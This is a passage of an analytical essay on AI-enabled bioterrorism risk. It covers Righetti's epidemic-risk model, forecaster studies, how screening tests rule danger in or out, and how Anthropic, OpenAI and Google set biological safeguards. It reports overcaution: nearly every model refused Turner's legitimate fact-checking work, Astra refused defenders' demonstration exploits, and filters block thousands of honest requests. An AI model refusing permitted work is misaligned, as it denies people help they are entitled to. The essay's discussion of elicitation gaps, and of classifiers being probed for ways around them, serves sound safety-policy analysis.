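Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated these terms for one scenario, in which one to five people deliberately start an epidemic. Righetti's model uses past cases, forecasts and interviews with experts to estimate how many people could do it, how many of them would try, how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

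Righetti mainly compares a world without AI assistance with one in which future models enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to produce a complex virus. In the second world, the models can also help write a satisfactory attack plan, and Righetti assumes that no one has added further safeguards.

| Righetti's estimate | Without AI | With both AI abilities |
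|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the annual risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people lack a PhD in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that people without one are much less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of capable people without such a PhD who make an attempt, which accounts for part of the sevenfold increase.

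Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures. By their median estimates, AI with these abilities would raise the annual chance from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement is limited support for the model, because they were responding to Righetti's own analysis and had few past attacks to check it against.

Under these assumptions, a 10-point gain in skill would be very serious, even if it sounds small next to the scores that models get on biology tests. The Active Site trial found no such gain, but it tested a harmless version of the work, and a trial of that size could easily miss a 10-point effect.

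### Would experts gain first?

Some critics think the novice trials test the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so a model might make them more dangerous long before it could guide a beginner through the same work. If so, a safety policy with novice success as its warning sign would be triggered too late. Some past attackers had advanced training, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a senior biodefense researcher.

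One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have PhDs in laboratory biology and 20 million have bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. If one in a million people in each group wanted to cause mass death, the larger group would include 20 such people and the smaller one probably none.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) shows how both sides could be right. In its model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps. Powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but weak actors are much more common. A successful attack most likely comes from a powerful actor when there are many steps, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

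In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten strong actors each have an 80% chance of success at every step, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance. The table shows the expected number of successes if each actor tries once.

| Steps required | Strong actors | Weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 16 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 80 |

If AI can do two of the six steps for everyone, the strong actors' successes rise by about 60%, while the weak actors' rise 25-fold. In this example, neither a trial of experts nor a trial of novices would show how much the danger had grown. The expert trial would suggest a modest increase, and the success rate in the novice trial would be only 0.16%, too low to measure with a few hundred participants.

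Righetti's figures show the same pattern. Without AI, and assuming each group is equally likely to get caught, laboratory biology PhDs make up about half of the capable people who would try. If AI gains both abilities, their share falls to about a tenth, even though twice as many of them can do the work. Experts may therefore benefit first, but people with less training could still account for most of the eventual increase in risk.

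The defense and biosecurity specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, think the focus on individuals trying to spread a virus has drawn attention away from states and organized terrorist groups. Organized groups have money, staff and time, so trials of novices or individual programmers don't resemble their situation.

Righetti, writing for METR, accepts that the Active Site trial directly tested only one kind of threat. Studying whether AI helps teams of experts create something new would be much harder, because there are fewer experts to recruit and no established procedure to judge them by. But Righetti thinks we can learn something about other threats from the trial, partly because models that score well in one field tend to score well in others. This is a reason to expect some carryover between fields, although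 the evidence is about models' scores rather than what people achieve with the models.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect the laboratory result to the risk of an outbreak. Before anyone knew the Active Site trial's results, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

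| | Internet only | With AI | AI rate divided by internet rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The typical forecaster predicted nearly twice the actual success rate without AI and more than five times the actual rate with it. Superforecasters came closest, and the biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

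The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard basic laboratory work is for a beginner. But the ratio between their two predictions was the smallest, at 1.3, and very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks by pooling the results of all five tasks. Dividing one median by another only roughly measures the uplift the virologists expected, but the close match suggests that someone can badly misjudge how difficult a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much AI helps.

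The respondents also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results gave a median of 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 best predictors it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus fell much more. So the forecasters thought the trial was quite informative about skill, but they considered skill only one of several things that determine the risk.

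Their estimates also moved closer together. They may have learned from the result, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group.

Parry and colleagues then asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the internet group and 25% of the AI group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. These answers lie close to a straight line:

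risk in % ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × s

Here s is the percentage of participants who succeed. The formula gives a risk of 0.3% when s is 5%, 0.7% when s is 25%, and 1.2% when s is 50%.

On this reading, about 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on novices' skill and could come from accidents, states or experts. The part that does depend on it rises from 0.1 points to 0.5, which is also fivefold. The forecasters may therefore have expected the risk from novices to grow in proportion to uplift, with the total only doubling because novices account for a minority of it at the start. Three median answers can't prove this, but the doubling doesn't show that harm generally grows more slowly than skill. If novices already accounted for most of the risk, the same uplift would raise the total more.

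The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They may be too cautious this time, since AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Few people predicted the trial's result correctly, even though its design was clear and it ended within months. Estimates of a rare outbreak years later deserve less trust, and a single year with or without an outbreak won't be enough to check them.

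### Do low harm estimates support the argument?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticized inferring what an attacker could do from what a model knows. They reviewed four early studies of whether AI helped people find information or plan an attack. The most alarming study had no control group. The two with the clearest comparisons, a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, found no statistically significant benefit compared with using the internet. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. They also noted that no study had tested how better access to information affects the later stages of an attack, and called for research on the whole process.

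The conclusion about current models is out of date. The OpenAI study used GPT-4, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues found that novices with newer models could outscore experts on several biology tests. They inferred that a growing number of people could get enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. Peppin and colleagues had warned about this step, and their criticism still applies, because the participants answered questions on a screen and the laboratory trial found a much smaller benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, still describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed and says that the size of the uplift may depend on how much users already know.

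Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against inferring harm from capability alone. A biological attack requires materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how, and governments can make some of these harder to get however AI develops. They point out that in cybersecurity, automated tools have been finding software flaws for years on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited too, partly because they have better access to their own systems.

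They accept that the adjustment was sometimes painful. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies may now be similarly exposed to AI-assisted attacks. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do, so they left new defenses out of their models. If they are right, defenders might win in the end but suffer serious losses first. It is also less clear that defenders have the same advantage in biology, where protecting a population takes much longer than updating a program.

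These are good reasons to think that a dangerous capability won't always lead to disaster, but they don't support premise 3. Materials and defenses would limit the harm from a given uplift even if test scores measured that uplift perfectly, so someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about defenses and still think the scores are accurate. And even if the scores exaggerate, a hospital with no working defenses could still be a worry, because a small uplift might be enough to attack it.

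## How should safety decisions treat tests that may mislead?

A developer usually has to choose a new model's safeguards before anyone knows how much its test scores overstate the help it could give an attacker. The scores may still be useful, because a test can be good at ruling out danger even if it is bad at confirming it.

### Ruling danger out and showing that it exists

To see how this works with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, meaning that without safeguards they would substantially help an attacker. A quick test flags 95% of the dangerous models, but also 70% of the harmless ones, because many of those can answer its questions without being much practical help. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

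| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 630 | 13% |
| Not flagged | 5 | 270 | 2% |
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If the test doesn't flag a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%. If the test does flag it, the chance rises only to 13%, so treating a flag as proof of danger would be wrong 87% of the time. The test is still useful because it provides some reassurance about the models it doesn't flag.

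The general rule uses odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of dangerous models with this result / share of harmless models with it)

A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, while no flag multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth.

That reassurance depends on good elicitation. If testers fail to draw out the models' full ability, the test might flag only 70% of the dangerous models and 50% of the rest, and about 6% of unflagged models would then be dangerous. OpenAI treats its results in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. It also says scores can be too high when a model with internet access looks up answers it couldn't have reached by reasoning.

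The reassurance also disappears as models improve. If a test flags 99% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones, a flagged model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. Quick biology tests are close to this point. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat every human expert's score on its question-based tests, though the results on longer tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the next model as highly capable on all its biology benchmarks. Developers have relied heavily on such tests. Epoch AI reviewed their biological risk evaluations and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

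### How developers have acted under uncertainty

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a positive case that a model was well below a danger threshold. If it couldn't, it had to apply stronger safeguards, even without evidence that the model was dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not, but expected that this might be harder to establish for a successor. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started putting the safeguards in place before any model required them.

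The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check prompts and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content about biological and other weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. It kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. Epoch AI considered the decision largely justified and thought only harder evaluations were likely to reduce the uncertainty much.

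OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. It rated the product "High" for biological and chemical risk, even though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines that level.

The test results were mixed. On virology troubleshooting, the model did no better than its predecessors, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but scored below the median expert's 42%. Seven experts who each tried it for three to five hours thought it could substantially help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a partly trained person back by months.

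OpenAI's main reason was that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 10%, the total increase would be 2.6-fold, but a comparison of any two neighboring models would probably not detect a difference. A developer that waits for a clear jump between releases could therefore pass the threshold without noticing.

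In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5, and in August 2026 it was still treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as High. A precaution adopted for lack of evidence can last a long time if the evidence stays unclear.

Sometimes the uncertainty ends quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, its highest level, in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would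 have gone several weeks without the added protection.

### What the current frameworks require as evidence

The three companies' current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. None requires proof from a trial with human participants before stronger safeguards apply.

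| Company | Biological threshold | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | A strong argument that users and small teams won't become much more likely to cause such harm |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | In practice, the company's own tests, outside assessments and expert ratings |
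| Google | Help for people or groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Early-warning tests, followed by a written safety case if a model reaches the threshold |

Anthropic no longer names in advance the tests that will determine its safety decisions, because it doesn't think anyone can yet specify them in detail. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that must cover test results, safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. These reports are closer than test scores to what the public needs to know, but they are harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment.

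Anthropic also limits what it promises. GovAI notes that the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current policy commits it to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced for Opus 4, but the "strong argument" is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

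Google sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a model before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the actual danger level, and if it is still far away, they may adjust the threshold. This is reasonable when most flagged models are harmless, as in the example above, but a company that kept moving the threshold on its own judgment would eventually get no early warning. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticizes Google's reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

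Google's threshold is also hard to test because it refers to expected harm, which depends on both what the model can do and how many people try an attack.

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its approach was still based on its 2025 framework. Models rated High need safeguards before release, according to The Decoder. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Until OpenAI chooses a number, even a perfect trial couldn't show whether a model had reached the threshold. Newer tests also lack a clear threshold. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory project that GPT-6.2 Astra had to run without help. The company did not yet know what result on that test should cause concern.

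### Righetti's proposal for regular trials

In the piece for METR on lessons from the Active Site trial, Righetti proposed that researchers run a trial with human participants about every six months, while developers continue to use benchmarks for each new model. The trials would show how much practical help corresponds to a given benchmark score.

For example, suppose a trial finds that models scoring 60% on a benchmark raise novices' success rate by 5 percentage points. A new model that scores 62% three months later would probably help novices about as much. If it scores 85% instead, the old trial is weak evidence of how much it helps, and the developer has a reason to run the next trial sooner.

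Developers often plan to launch a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it, so Righetti doesn't propose a trial for every release. SecureBio had eight days with the early versions of GPT-5.5, while participants in the laboratory trial worked for eight weeks.

Even twice-yearly trials would lag behind new models. Active Site's trial started in June 2025, and the results came out eight months later. If a new trial started every six months and also took eight months, the latest results would always be about models chosen 8 to 14 months earlier. Righetti suggests that a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting people as new models appear, might suit a period when decisions need constant evidence.

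The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is modest by industry standards. Righetti compares this with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Benchmarks are cheaper per result because developers can rerun them on every new model. But models often outscore experts within months, and after that a benchmark can't do much to rule out danger.

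Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. Larger trials would cost more, though probably not in proportion, because most of the expense is fixed. At Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant, a 500-person trial would cost at most $6.2 million. Righetti says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. However, splitting the same people between two models would leave fewer to test each one.

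A small trial gives weak reassurance. Take the 725 flagged models from the earlier example, 13% of which are dangerous. Suppose a trial detects 40% of the dangerous ones, about the same as Active Site's chance of detecting a doubled success rate, and raises a false alarm for 5% of the harmless ones. A model that passes still has a 9% chance of being dangerous. If a larger trial detects 80% of the dangerous models with the same false alarm rate, that chance falls to 3%.

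A trial doesn't have to be huge if the effect that would change a decision is large. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result with clearer policy implications. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gain over the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's internet group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 65 people per group, which is fewer than the original trial had.

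Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If trial results take eight months and the safeguards take another six, a dangerous model could be in public use for 14 months without them. Using safeguards early also lets developers find and fix needless refusals while less is at stake.

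### Releases that can't be reversed

The plan depends on developers being able to correct a mistake after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model when a trial finds a problem. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely.

Developers can't withdraw a downloadable model after release, because people keep their copies. Trial results that arrive after release can be used to warn governments and other developers, but they can't protect anyone from that model. Developers therefore need the evidence before they release such a model.

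Under its framework, Google can release a model's weights (the files needed to run it) even when the model is above a danger threshold, if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It couldn't undo the release if that judgment proved wrong.

Downloadable models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can delay harm. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, reports an estimate from Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading ones. If a trial of a closed model takes eight months to find a danger, anyone might already be able to download an equally capable model. This is a reason to test downloadable models early.

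Even a closed release is only partly reversible, since withdrawing a model doesn't erase what users have learned from it. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, though, people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens. That is more plausible for cyberattacks, where attempts are common, than for biological attacks, where the first sign of misuse could be an outbreak.

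### The costs of acting too early or too late

The choice between ruling danger out and waiting for proof depends on how bad each mistake is. With the same 1,000 invented models, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for adding safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards | Dangerous models without them |
|---|---|---|
| Add them unless the quick test rules danger out | 630 | 5 |
| Wait for a trial that detects 40% of dangerous models | 32 | 62 |
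| Wait for a trial that detects 80% of dangerous models | 32 | 24 |

Compared with waiting for the weaker trial, the cautious rule adds safeguards to about 655 more models, of which 57 are dangerous. The rule is worthwhile if safeguarding a dangerous model prevents harm worth at least 11.5 times the cost of safeguarding one model. That is easy to believe for a possible catastrophe but might not be for minor misuse, especially if the safeguards are expensive or easy to get around.

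The burden of safeguards falls largely on people with legitimate work to do. Anthropic admits that its classifiers may sometimes block harmless requests. In September, Turner (2026) described in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* trying to use AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner eventually checked the facts by hand. OpenAI says that Astra's extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. At launch, Astra also refused to write the demonstration exploits that defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real.

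Even an accurate filter mostly blocks honest users, because they far outnumber people planning harm. Suppose 10 of every million biology requests come from someone planning harm, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would stop nine or ten dangerous requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still blocking 95% of dangerous requests would spare about 4,000 legitimate ones.

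Delaying a release affects even more people. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. Its chief executive announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also presents AI as the most effective way to speed up biomedical research. If Amodei is right about the benefits, a needless delay could also lead to deaths, although they would be much harder to trace to a decision than deaths from an attack.

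Where the possible harm is severe, it makes sense to add safeguards early, because a developer can usually lift a needless safeguard later but can't undo an attack. This holds as long as the developer keeps checking whether the safeguards are still necessary. The developer can also reduce the burden on legitimate users by exempting people it has vetted. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and OpenAI planned to loosen Astra's restrictions for defenders within weeks of its launch.
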